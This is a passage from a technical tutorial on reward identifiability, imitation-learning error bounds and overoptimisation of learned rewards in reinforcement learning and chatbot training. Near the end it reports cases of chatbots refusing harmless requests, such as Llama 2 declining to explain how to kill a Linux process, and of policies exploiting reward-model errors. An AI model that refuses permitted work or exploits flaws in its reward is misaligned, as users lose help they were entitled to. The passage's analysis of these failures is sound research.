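In the example of the two rooms, the woman chose room B with probability 0.8, and two of the rewards that fit her behaviour had values of 0 and 10 for B. If the discount rate changes to 0, only the immediate reward counts.

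| Present room | Reward with $v(B) = 0$: to A, to B | Best move | Reward with $v(B) = 10$: to A, to B | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.61, −0.22 | B | −1.61, −9.22 | A |
| B | −1.61, −0.22 | B | 8.39, 0.78 | A |

The two rewards produce identical behaviour at a discount rate of 0.9 but favour opposite moves in both rooms at a rate of 0. For going to B, the bracket is $10(\gamma' - 0.9)$, which is negative when the new rate $\gamma'$ is below 0.9 and outweighs her preference of 1.39 for B when $\gamma'$ is below about 0.76.

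Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories are more robust. They rule out the averaged version above, though not potential shaping itself, so the error is only $(\gamma' - \gamma)\,d(s')$. This error disappears if the discount rate stays the same, even if the transition probabilities change. A judge's comparisons of dry walks, flooded walks and road walks would therefore be enough to choose a route after the drainage work.

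### Transfer experiments with rewards that ignore the action

One way to make demonstrations transfer is to learn a reward that does not depend on the action. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) tested this in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" first tested its method on a simulated point that had to reach a goal in a maze. The point could get around a wall only on the left during training, and only on the right during the test. The paper compared its method with an older adversarial method, using each to learn rewards that depended on the state alone and rewards that also depended on the action. Only the paper's method with state-only rewards consistently took the point to the goal in the changed maze. The policy from training and the rewards that depended on the action sent the point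 along the old route, which was now blocked.

If a reward can depend on the action, it may be just $\ln \pi(a|s)$, which reflects a demonstrator's habits but not the reasons for them. For the noisy commuter, this reward would still be higher for the road even after a boardwalk had made the path the better choice.

Their second test used a simulated four-legged robot called the "ant". They learned a reward from a healthy ant running forward and used it to train an ant with two disabled legs. Copying the healthy gait helps little because the disabled ant has to move differently.

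Later groups had mixed results with the same tests. *f-IRL* (2020) used Fu's code for the ant but could not match the published performance of the adversarial method. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tried a variant that reuses old experience. The variant completed the maze, though its performance varied widely, and it failed to relearn to walk when the gait had to change a lot. It had not been tuned separately for each environment.

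*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that rewards transferred more consistently when one reinforcement-learning algorithm inferred the reward and another trained the new agent. To check that this wasn't luck, the paper took six versions of the reward from late in training for each task and trained agents on each version with five random seeds. All six transferred satisfactorily. The maze reward was ready to transfer after 4 million training steps, and the ant reward after 9 million. A reward taken too early may therefore transfer badly even if the method is sound.

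Besides the conditions on transitions and training described earlier, the theory behind the method requires the target reward to depend only on the state. An experimenter can ensure this when designing a maze, but nobody can check it for a person. A reward that ignores the action cannot represent someone who cares which state an action leads to but also dislikes the effort it takes.

### Demonstrations under several conditions

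More demonstrations under the same conditions add nothing once the policy is known, but demonstrations under other conditions can. Theorem 2 of Cao and colleagues considers two noisy demonstrators with the same reward $R(s,a)$ but different discount rates or transition probabilities. Each one's policy determines the reward up to her state values, so

$$\lambda \ln \pi_1(a|s) + v_1(s) - \gamma_1 \mathbb{E}_1[v_1(s')] = \lambda \ln \pi_2(a|s) + v_2(s) - \gamma_2 \mathbb{E}_2[v_2(s')].$$

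With $n$ states and $k$ actions, these are $nk$ linear equations in $2n$ unknown values. If the two situations differ enough, the solution is unique apart from a constant, and so is the reward. The reward's constant has no effect on behaviour in a setting of this kind.

In the two rooms, let $d = v(B) - v(A)$ at the original discount rate of 0.9. If she discounts at $\gamma'$ instead, her log-odds of choosing B are

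$$1.39 - (0.9 - \gamma')\,d.$$

At $\gamma' = 0.5$, she would choose B 80% of the time if $d$ were 0, but only 7% if $d$ were 10. Observing how often she chooses B at this $\gamma'$ therefore gives $d$, and with it all four rewards up to a common constant.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned Cao's condition into a test that a computer can run. Let $T_a$ be the transition matrix for action $a$. If only the discount rate differs, stack the matrices $T_{a_1} - T_{a_2}$, $T_{a_1} - T_{a_3}$ and so on. The two demonstrators identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the stack has rank $n-1$, where the rank is the number of independent rows. For the two rooms,

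$$T_A - T_B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

has rank 1, which is what the test requires, so any two different discount rates will do.

The test assumes unlimited data. With finite data, the estimate of $d$ becomes less precise as the two rates get closer. After 2,500 observed moves at each rate, the difference between two log-odds near 1.39 has a standard error of about 0.07. This becomes an error of about 0.18 in $d$ when the rates are 0.9 and 0.5, and an error of 7 when they are 0.9 and 0.89. Cao and colleagues make this point more generally when they say the system of equations needs to be well conditioned.

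It is also hard to find someone whose patience changes by a known amount while everything else about her stays the same. Changes in the environment are easier to find. Rolland and colleagues suggest observing one person as she adapts to an environment that changes over time, which they consider especially relevant to economics.

The drainage work is a change of this kind. A noisy commuter who can't see the water from home takes the path on 35% of mornings before the work and 67% afterwards. If the observer knows her other rewards, these frequencies give average first-step rewards of 0.4 and 1.7, and the two resulting equations have only one solution, $x = 3$ and $y = -10$. Theorem 2 assumes a common reward, which is a stronger assumption than it looks when transition probabilities change. Here the average reward for taking the path changes with the flooding, so the observer has to let the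 reward depend on the next state for the theorem to apply directly.

When transition probabilities may differ, the rank test uses a larger matrix, which must have rank $2n-1$. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and the matrix had the required rank of 35 in all of them. In a grid of 100 squares, they recovered the reward up to a constant from two experts whose moves went astray with probabilities 0.2 and 0.4. The test is less reliable when the transition probabilities are estimated, because tiny errors can make a matrix that fails appear to pass. A matrix is safe from this if what they call its second-smallest eigenvalue exceeds $\epsilon\sqrt{2k}\,\max(\gamma_1, \gamma_2)$, where $\epsilon$ bounds the error in each transition matrix. With four actions, a discount rate of 0.9 and an error of 0.01, the threshold is about 0.025.

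Some rewards remain ambiguous no matter how many experts the observer watches. Rolland and colleagues prove this for states that include an exogenous variable, such as the weather, which changes independently of the agent and the other variables. Suppose the commuter's reward is 5 higher on every sunny day, whichever way she walks. She can't control the weather, so this bonus never affects her choices. The bonus is harmless unless somebody uses the reward for an agent that can influence the weather.

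Rolland and colleagues therefore give a second, milder test. Rewards learned from some experts are good enough for a new environment if and only if watching another expert there would not narrow the feasible set. They tried this in a 400-state grid where wind pushed the agent. Four experts, each facing different winds, narrowed the set as far as possible. The recovered reward was still wrong, but an agent trained on it acted optimally under a wind pattern that none of the experts had faced.

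Relatedly, demonstrations from experts at two different discount rates are sometimes enough to choose optimal behaviour at every other rate. This works if there is an action, such as standing still, that can be taken before or after any other action without changing the probabilities of where the two lead.

### Environments chosen by the observer

Optimal demonstrators reveal less than the noisy ones considered so far in this comparison, but an observer who can choose the environments can still learn a lot from them. According to Cao and colleagues, Amin and Singh (2016) and a follow-up paper showed that with suitably chosen environments, an observer can identify a state-only reward up to its scale and a constant.

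The commuter example shows why it helps to let the observer choose the conditions. Suppose the observer can set the probability $q$ of a flood, and the commuter knows $q$ and always takes the better route. She is indifferent when $12(1-q) - q = 10$, or $q = 2/13$, about 15%. The observer can find this point by repeated halving, as with the judge of gambles. It shows that the difference in reward between the road and the dry path is 2/13 of the difference between the flooded path and the dry one. The commuter reveals this by walking, without answering any questions. A programmer can change the odds in a simulation as often as she likes, but an observer can rarely control whether a real path floods.

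### Assumptions that narrow the feasible set

If new conditions are unavailable, assumptions about the form of the reward can help instead. A known deadline is especially useful. Suppose the woman in the two rooms knows how many moves she has left, and her reward is the same at every step. On her last move, she has no future to consider, so her choice depends only on immediate rewards, as it would at a discount rate of 0. With $v(B) = 0$ in the earlier table, she still goes from A to B 80% of the time on that move. With $v(B) = 10$, she does so about once in 2,000 times.

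Cao and colleagues prove that a reward function that doesn't change before a known deadline is identifiable up to an added constant if the observer knows any final reward, the agent can reach every state, and its actions lead to sufficiently varied patterns of visits. In the two rooms, two moves are enough to identify it. Ten moves provide about twenty log-odds, and there are only three reward differences to account for them. Most patterns of behaviour would contradict the assumption that the reward doesn't change, so the observer can partly check it.

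Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, consider rewards that change over time. This makes the ambiguity worse, because every time step adds its own free state values. They look for the explanation with the fewest changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the end, extending the current period for as long as a single constant reward can explain the policy, then records a change and begins a new period. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes in polynomial time. The explanation with the fewest changes may still be wrong, for example if somebody's tastes drift a little every day.

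Another assumption is that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features. Rolland and colleagues tried this in a 400-state economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates independently of its decisions. Two experts produced a matrix of rank 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward up to a constant. They then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment. This made the reward exactly identifiable, with no free constant, because these three features cannot produce a reward that is the same everywhere.

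One expert may be enough to identify a reward that depends only on the present state. Rolland and colleagues note that the condition for this is the same as the rank condition for two discount rates. In the example of the two rooms, if the woman's reward depends only on where she is, she should choose B with the same probability from either room. Different probabilities would contradict that assumption, but equal ones would not confirm it, because rewards that depend on the move would fit equally well.

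### Combining demonstrations and comparisons

Skalse and colleagues prove that two kinds of data together leave strictly less ambiguity than either does alone if each can distinguish some rewards that the other can't (Theorem 4.1). In a fixed environment, however, most kinds of data leave similar ambiguities, so adding a second may help less than one would hope.

Sometimes the gain is large. Suppose a judge compares road walks with dry river walks all summer, and her answers show that the dry walk is worth 2 more. If the road's return is 10, the dry walk's is 12. She never sees a flood. Separately, the frequency with which she takes the path in ordinary weather implies an average return of 9.4, as before. The flooded walk must then be worth

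$$\frac{9.4 - 0.8 \times 12}{0.2} = -1.$$

Neither source could give this number alone. But dividing by 0.2 multiplies any error in the average by five, and the calculation assumes that her answers and her walks follow the same scale. If she answers questions more carefully than she chooses routes, the result will be wrong.

### Acting when many rewards still fit

In practice many rewards often remain. According to Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, most existing algorithms pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and act as if it were the target. They propose choosing whatever has the smallest loss in the worst case. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the feasible set and $\ell(r,x)$ the loss from choosing $x$ if $r$ is the target reward. The choice $x$ may be a policy, a prediction or a reward. Their rule is

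$$x^* \in \arg\min_x\, \max_{r \in \mathcal{F}}\, \ell(r,x),$$

and the worst-case loss that remains,

$$I = \min_x\, \max_{r \in \mathcal{F}}\, \ell(r,x),$$

is what they call the uninformativeness of the data for that use. Where the test of Skalse and colleagues says only whether the ambiguity can do harm, this says how much.

Before the drainage work, the observer knows the commuter's other rewards and the average of 0.4 for stepping onto the path. He wants to plan her route for after the work. If he also knows that her first-step rewards lie between −10 and 10, the new average could be as low as −0.8, with rewards of −2 for the dry path and 10 for the flooded one, or as high as 1.7, with her real rewards of 3 and −10. The path could therefore be anything from 1.8 worse than the road to 0.7 better.

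| Policy | Regret if the path is 0.7 better | Regret if the path is 1.8 worse | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the road | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Always take the path | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Take the path on 28% of mornings | 0.504 | 0.504 | 0.504 |

The rule picks the third policy, and the uninformativeness is 0.504. For planning at the old flooding odds, the uninformativeness of the same data is zero, because the road is 0.6 better under every reward that fits them.

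Suppose he instead wants to estimate how much better the path will be than the road. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the best answer is the midpoint of the possible range, and that the worst-case error is half the range's width. Here the answer is −0.55, with an error of at most 1.25. An answer based on an arbitrary reward from the feasible set could be wrong by 2.5.

They built an algorithm for questions of this second kind. It accepts demonstrations from nearly optimal experts and comparisons of trajectories or whole policies, and finds the two ends of the range by convex optimisation, which computers can do efficiently. In their example, a simulated person named Alice values a ball, a square and a triangle on a three-lane road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. Her true preference for always steering right over always steering left is 0.39. From six pieces of feedback, the algorithm found a range from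 −0.62 to 1.02 and gave an estimate of 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82. Because the range includes zero, the feedback was not enough to determine which policy she preferred. An algorithm that picked one reward would have given an answer without showing this uncertainty.

The minimax rule is cautious, and its results depend on the limits placed on the reward. If the commuter's first-step rewards could lie between −20 and 20, the uninformativeness would rise from 0.504 to 1.19. The rule also gives unlikely rewards as much weight as likely ones. If the observer thought every value between −1.8 and 0.7 equally likely, always choosing the road would lower his expected regret from 0.25 to 0.10. Lazzati and Metelli choose the worst case because they assume that nobody has probabilities for the rewards, so their rule is less useful to someone with good reasons for a prior.

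If we don't yet know how the reward will be used, $x$ can itself be a reward, and the loss can be its distance from the target. The best choice may then be a reward that doesn't fit the data. For example, if only $R$ and $-R$ are possible, as in the planner problem, the reward closest to both is zero everywhere, which is neither of them.

### Distances that ignore harmless differences

An ordinary distance between rewards is misleading because it counts differences that have no effect on how policies rank. The Euclidean distance between the two rewards in the table for the two rooms is 13.5, but at a discount rate of 0.9 they rank all policies in the same order.

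The distances known as EPIC and STARC remove harmless differences before comparing anything. EPIC, which Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020, first replaces each reward by

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\right],$$

where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are drawn independently from fixed distributions, with the same one for $S$ and $S'$. If $R$ changes by $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, the expectation changes by exactly the opposite amount, so potential shaping has no effect on $C(R)$. The distance is then $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two results. Correlation ignores scale and constants, so the distance runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

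EPIC does not use the environment's transition probabilities, so it distinguishes the commuter who gets 3 and −10 on the path from the one who gets −2 and 10, although they behave alike at the old flooding odds. STARC, the family of distances that Skalse and Abate used in their work on misspecification, does use them and treats the two commuters as the same.

One STARC distance compares the two rewards in the two-room example using a policy that picks each room with probability 0.5. For each reward, it calculates how much better or worse each move is than the policy's average. At a discount rate of 0.9, going to B is 0.69 better than average and going to A is 0.69 worse, from either room and under both rewards. Each reward's list of four numbers is then divided by its length, the square root of the sum of its squares, so that scale doesn't matter. The STARC distance is half the ordinary distance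 between the two resulting lists, which is 0 here because the lists are identical.

At a discount rate of 0, the first reward gives the same list as before. Under the second reward, going to B is now 3.81 worse than average and going to A is 3.81 better. After the division, the two lists are exact opposites, so the distance between the rewards is now 1, the maximum. A small STARC distance in the training environment is therefore no evidence that a reward will work in another environment.

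## When the policy leaves the data

Some ambiguity would remain even with unlimited data, but real datasets are also finite and come from particular situations. A trained policy can end up outside those situations in three ways. A policy that imitates an expert may make a mistake and reach states missing from the expert's demonstrations. A policy that maximises a learned reward may find behaviour unlike anything in the data used to learn that reward. Finally, users may deploy the system in environments, or give it prompts, that training did not include.

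Suppose a delivery robot copies the commuter's walk. If it takes a wrong turn, it has no record of what she would do on that street. If its makers instead train it on the dry-summer comparisons, it will take the river path every day. Even a robot that makes no mistakes at home will meet unfamiliar streets if its makers sell it in another town. Better training reduces the wrong turns, but it doesn't stop the robot from taking the river path, and a more thorough optimiser is more likely to find that overrated route.

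### How an imitator's mistakes add up

The simplest use of demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state without inferring a reward. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) points out that the policy is trained on states the expert visited but tested on states it reaches itself. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that this mismatch leads to a regret bound that grows with the square of the task's length.

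To see where the square comes from, take a task of $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and an expert who always does the same thing in the same state. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability that the learner would disagree with the expert in the state that the expert reaches at step $t$, and let $\epsilon$ be the average of these probabilities. Imagine that the learner and the expert start together and meet the same chance events. They visit the same states until their first disagreement, which happens at step $t$ with probability at most $\epsilon_t$. After that the learner could be anywhere, so each of the $T-t+1$ steps from then on may cost up to 1 more than the expert's. Therefore

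$$\text{extra cost} \ \le\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \ \le\ T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t \ =\ T^2\epsilon.$$

One factor of $T$ counts the chances to go wrong, and the other counts the steps that a single error can spoil.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a quick version of the argument for a learner with the same error rate at every step. The probability that its first mistake comes at step $t$ is $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$, and if it is lost from then on, it loses $T-t+1$ steps. With an error rate of one in a thousand, this gives:

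| Length of task | Expected mistakes in the expert's states | Expected steps lost if the learner never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 |

Lengthening the task from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the loss by about 90. The growth then slows because a policy can't lose more steps than the task has.

The bound is tight in the sense that some problems do produce quadratic growth. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each symbol of a sequence from the one before. If the program errs 1% of the time when given the correct previous symbol, his formula gives about 0.5 mistakes in 10 symbols and 29 in 100 when it has to rely on its own predictions. In problems with a discount rate $\gamma$ instead of a fixed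 length, $1/(1-\gamma)$ replaces $T$. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) proves a bound proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, so raising the discount rate from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the bound a hundred times larger.

Many mistakes are less serious than this because the learner can recover, as when a driver who drifts towards the kerb steers back. Ross and colleagues let $u$ be the largest extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. They measure the error rate $\epsilon$ in the states that the learner itself visits. Suppose the learner controls only the first step, then the first two, and so on up to all $T$. Each extension adds at most $u$ times the probability of a disagreement at the new step, so the total extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$. If $u$ is 3, the extra cost of a 1,000-step task with an error rate of 0.001 is at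 most 3, compared with 368 in the table. But the expert's demonstrations don't show how often the learner errs in the states it visits, so measuring $\epsilon$ requires new data.

### How much of the growth is avoidable

The quadratic bound describes how much a given error rate can hurt performance, not how well a learner could do with the same demonstrations. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) notes that in Ross and Bagnell's worst case, a single expert trajectory is enough to learn the task perfectly.

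Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the performance gap between the cloned policy and the expert can grow linearly with the number of steps $T$ if the expert doesn't randomise and the same policy applies at every step. The older argument bounds the error at an average step by roughly $\ln N / n$, where $N$ is the number of candidate policies and $n$ the number of demonstrations, and then multiplies by $T$ twice. Their version of cloning chooses the policy that makes the expert's recorded actions most probable. They bound the probability that this policy departs from the expert anywhere in the trajectory, also by roughly $\ln N / n$, so they multiply by $T$ only once. With 1,000 candidates and 1,000 demonstrations, the probability of a departure is on the order of 0.007, whether the task has ten steps or a thousand.

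They tested this by training clones on a simulated walker and an Atari game, with tasks of different lengths. Regret did not grow with task length when rewards were scaled to make the lengths comparable. Their results for language generation were less clear.

This makes imitation look better than its reputation, but only under certain conditions. The quadratic growth returns if the expert follows a separate rule at each step, and it is sometimes unavoidable when the expert randomises. The main results also assume that the expert's policy is among those the learner can choose from, which is false for a robot that lacks a sensor the expert relied on. Foster and colleagues accept that practitioners have often seen errors amplify, and suspect that existing theory is too coarse to explain why.

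Unlike a behavioural clone, an agent with a learned reward can plan a way back after a mistake. But this requires the reward to be right in states the expert never visited, where an optimal expert's demonstrations barely constrain it. In *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2024) study the case where the learner has only fixed records and must also estimate the transition probabilities. They prove that the transition records need to cover only the states and actions the expert visits for the learned reward to explain the expert's actions nearly as well as the best candidate would. This doesn't guarantee an accurate reward anywhere else, so their method penalises the agent for going where its model of the world is uncertain.

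### Splitting regret into two reward errors

A policy that maximises a learned reward doesn't need to make a mistake to leave the data. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's expected return under the target reward and $\hat J(\pi)$ its expected return under the learned reward. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy and $\hat\pi$ the one that maximises $\hat J$. Adding and subtracting the same terms gives

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \big[J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

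The middle bracket is never positive, because $\hat\pi$ has the highest learned return. Regret is therefore at most the amount by which the learned reward underestimates the best policy's return plus the amount by which it overestimates $\hat\pi$'s, so the bound depends only on errors about these two policies.

What can the data say about these two errors? Take a single prompt, and let $\mu(y)$ be the probability of response $y$ in the data. Let $\epsilon$ be the average size of the reward error over the data, and let $C_\pi$ be the coverage ratio of a policy, meaning the largest value of $\pi(y)/\mu(y)$. Then

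$$\big|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)\big| \ \le\ \sum_y \pi(y)\,\big|\hat r(y) - r(y)\big| \ \le\ C_\pi \sum_y \mu(y)\,\big|\hat r(y) - r(y)\big| \ =\ C_\pi\,\epsilon,$$

and so

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \ \le\ (C_{\pi^*} + C_{\hat\pi})\,\epsilon.$$

A low average error is reassuring only if both ratios are small. Consider a prompt with a usual response and an odd one.

| | Usual response | Odd response |
|---|---|---|
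| Probability in the data | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Target reward | 0.8 | 0 |
| Learned reward | 0.8 | 1 |

The learned reward is right for the usual response and wrong by 1 for the odd one, so the average error is 0.001. The policy that maximises it always gives the odd response. Its predicted reward is 1, its true reward is 0, and its regret is 0.8. In the three brackets, the underrating of the best policy is 0, the middle term is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, and the overrating of the chosen policy is 1. The coverage ratio is about 1 for the best policy and 1,000 for the chosen one, so the bound is 1.001. This is slightly higher than the actual regret because the bound ignores the negative middle term.

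Making the odd response rarer doesn't reduce the regret. If its probability in the data were one in a million, the average error would also be one in a million, but the coverage ratio would be a million and the regret would still be 0.8.

An error like this can easily arise. If the developers draw both responses in each pair from the data, 500 comparisons will include about one pair that compares the odd response with the usual one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the judge prefers the odd response with probability $1/(1+e^{0.8})$, or 0.31. If she does so in the only such pair, the fitted reward will rank the odd response higher. A test on fresh comparisons from the same source will hardly reveal the error, since it affects only 0.2% of the pairs. Lambert and Calandra report in *The Alignment Ceiling* that reward models often reach at most 60–75% accuracy on such tests, so nobody would notice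 a difference of 0.2 percentage points.

Coverage ratios can be enormous for language models. If a policy makes each word of a 100-word response just 10% more probable than it is in the data, the whole response becomes $1.1^{100}$, or nearly 14,000, times more probable. Song and colleagues call coverage global when a single limit on this ratio holds for every possible policy. That limit must be at least the number of possible responses, because one of the policies always gives the response that is rarest in the data. Llama 3, an example in the 2026 tutorial by Zeng and colleagues, builds text from about 128,000 word pieces. These can form about $10^{51}$ sequences of ten pieces, so a global limit would be too large to be useful.

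Local coverage is a more realistic condition. It limits the ratio only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference policy. This is still an assumption, because a small divergence does not guarantee a small ratio. Song and colleagues calculate that if the divergence is $\kappa$, the ratio for a response to which the new policy gives probability $\pi(y)$ can be as large as $e^{\kappa/\pi(y)}$. For a divergence of 1 and a response that the new policy gives 10% of the time, this limit is about 22,000.

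### Why maximisation favours overestimates

In the odd-response example, the learned reward happened to be too high. If it had given the odd response −1 instead, the error would have been just as large but harmless, because the policy would have stayed with the usual response. An underestimate does harm only if it affects the best policy, whereas an overestimate of any poor response can do harm if it is large enough to rank that response above the good ones.

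Choosing the response with the highest learned reward also tends to select one whose reward is overestimated, and the overestimate tends to grow as the optimiser searches more responses. Suppose that 100 responses all have a target reward of 0, and that their learned rewards have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest learned reward will be about 2.5. Among 10,000 such responses, it will be about 3.9.

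The effect is stronger when the data are uneven. Suppose there are 10 common responses with a target reward of 1 and errors of about 0.1, and 100 rare ones with a target reward of 0 and errors of about 1. The best-scoring common response gets about 1.15 and the best-scoring rare one about 2.5, so the policy nearly always picks a rare response and has a regret of 1. The common responses are passed over because the data support them well, which makes their scores too accurate to reach 2.5.

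Maximisation isn't always harmful. If errors are small compared with the real differences between responses, the highest-scoring response is still a good one. If the learned reward overrates every response by the same amount, the choice doesn't change. A neural network's errors are also not independent, since similar responses tend to have similar errors.

If a reward model overrates a whole style of answer, the policy can move towards that style gradually instead of having to find a single unusual response by chance. Lambert and Calandra think this happens with chatbots, where reward models give too much credit to phrases that don't help the user and training then exploits the error. They connect it with wordiness, hedging and needless refusals. Their position paper collects cases and doesn't measure the effect, but controlled experiments have measured it.

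### A reward that converges and a policy that does not improve

The odd response leaves open the possibility that a somewhat larger dataset would cure the problem. Zhu and colleagues prove that this can fail at every sample size. Their result has two halves. The first is the earlier bound for a reward that is a weighted sum of known features: the typical error on the compared pairs shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. In matrix form, if $\Delta$ is the error in the weights and $v_i$ the difference in features in comparison $i$, that typical error is

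$$\|\Delta\|_{\Sigma} = \sqrt{\Delta^\top \Sigma\,\Delta}, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n v_i v_i^\top.$$

This is a norm weighted by the data. The second half is their Theorem 3.9, which describes a problem with four options where the policy that picks the option with the highest fitted reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for every $n$ above 1.

The target weights are −1, 0.1 and 0.9. The learner knows that the weights add up to zero and that the sum of their squares is at most 4. The judge compares A with B $n-1$ times and B with C once. She never sees D, which is the best option.

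| Option | Features | Target reward | Comparisons it appears in | Learned reward if B beats C, for large $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 0 | −0.9 | $n-1$ | 1.46 |
| B | 1, 0, 0 | −1 | $n$ | 1.36 |
| C | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0, 1, 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

A and B differ only in the second feature, so their many comparisons determine the second weight accurately. B and C differ only in the first feature, so the first weight depends on the judge's one answer about that pair. C is better by 1, but the judge prefers B with probability $1/(1+e)$, or about 0.27. If she prefers B, increasing the first weight always makes her answer more probable, so the fit raises that weight until it reaches the limit on the squared weights, at about 1.36, although its true value is −1. A then has the highest learned reward, so the policy chooses A and loses 0.1 − (−0.9) = 1 compared with D. If she prefers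 C, the fit makes the first weight negative, and the policy correctly chooses D. For large $n$ the expected regret is therefore about 0.27.

The published proof covers samples above 500, where it multiplies 0.26 by a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 1 to get a lower bound of 0.13 on the expected regret. Smaller samples need a slightly different argument. If B beats C, the fitted first weight is positive whenever A wins at most 80% of its comparisons with B, which has a probability of at least 0.47 at any sample size. A positive first weight places A above D and B above C, so the policy picks A or B and loses at least 1. The expected regret is therefore at least 0.27 × 0.47, or about 0.13.

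The two halves of the result are compatible because only one of the $n$ comparisons tests the first weight. The error of 2.36 in that weight adds $2.36/\sqrt{n}$ to the weighted norm. This is 0.024 for 10,000 comparisons and shrinks as $n$ grows, while the error itself stays the same.

Coverage is poor even though A appears in almost every comparison. Comparisons only measure differences in reward, and a single answer connects A and B to C and D. Because comparisons leave a constant free, whether the fit overrates A or underrates D depends partly on which reward is fixed. With C's reward fixed at 0, the fit overrates A by 2.36 and gets D right. If A's reward is fixed at its true value instead, the fit underrates D by 2.36. Preference data therefore needs comparisons that connect a response with the alternatives the policy will choose among, however often that response appears.

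The theorem assumes that the data contain exactly one comparison of B with C at every sample size, so the share of such comparisons falls as the dataset grows. If they made up a fixed 1% of the data, 10,000 comparisons would include 100 of them, and the chance that B won at least half would be less than one in a million. The theorem shows that a large dataset doesn't make up for having only a handful of comparisons on the point that matters. Language models are exposed to this problem because even a very large dataset may contain only one or two comparisons for each of many unusual features. However, the data in the same construction determine the second weight, and with it D's advantage over C, very well. A pessimistic method, which marks options down when there are few data about them, therefore chooses D reliably once $n$ is large.

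### New users and new surroundings

A policy can also leave the data when the prompts change, even if it responds to each prompt as before. Suppose 1% of the training prompts are about computers, and a chatbot has an average regret of 0.8 on those and none on the rest. Its average regret in training is 0.008. If 30% of users' prompts are about computers, its average regret in use is 0.24. More generally, if no prompt is more than $K$ times as frequent among users as in training, the average regret in use is at most $K$ times the average regret in training. In this example, $K$ is 30. If users send prompts that could never appear in training, no finite $K$ exists and this bound doesn't apply.

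The calculation resembles the one for responses, but the cause and the ways to detect it are different. When optimisation has led a policy to an overrated response, developers can detect this by showing a judge the policy's current answers. That check misses failures on new prompts if it uses only the old ones, which the policy may answer perfectly. Robots face the same difficulty when transition probabilities change, which can make a well-fitted reward favour the wrong action.

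Lambert and Calandra observe that developers fit reward models to a closed set of preference data that doesn't match the end users. They mention a version of the chatbot Llama 2 that refused to answer "How do I kill a Linux process", where "kill" means stopping a program. The training prompts may have contained many questions about killing people and few about system administration. Or the reward model may have overrated refusals in general, so that training produced too many of them. The refusal alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Developers would need new prompts to fix the first problem and more judgements of refusals to fix the second.

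Adding the new prompts to training is not enough, because the reward model then has to score responses to prompts outside its own data. If it overrates some of those responses, optimisation will push the policy towards them too.

### Where the data are thin and where they are missing

Poor estimates and ambiguity are closely related, and the matrix $\Sigma$ of Zhu and colleagues contains both. Its eigenvalues measure how much the compared pairs differ along each independent direction in the space of features. If the eigenvalue for a direction is $\lambda$, their bound limits the error in that direction to

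$$C\sqrt{\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{n\,\lambda}},$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $\delta$ the probability that the bound fails. If $\lambda$ is zero, there is no limit for any $n$, and the reward is ambiguous. If $\lambda$ is small but positive, the limit becomes useful only when $n$ is much larger than $1/\lambda$. In the four-option problem, the second weight has an eigenvalue close to 1, which is why the fit gets it right. The first weight's eigenvalue is $1/n$, so $n$ cancels and the limit never shrinks. No comparison tests the third weight, and only the rule that the weights add up to zero determines it. That ambiguity is harmless, because none of the options has the third feature.

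If each option has its own separate reward, the free constants described earlier appear as zero eigenvalues. One eigenvalue is always zero, for the constant that all the options share. A second is close to zero when only a few comparisons connect two groups of options, and exactly zero when none do. The 2026 tutorial by Zeng and colleagues offers knowing the reward of one reference action as a way to single out a reward, but when no comparisons connect the groups, this settles only the options in that action's group.

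The odd response shows that ambiguity and distribution mismatch differ little in a finite dataset. Its target reward is 0.8 lower than that of the usual response. The table gives the standard error of the estimated difference.

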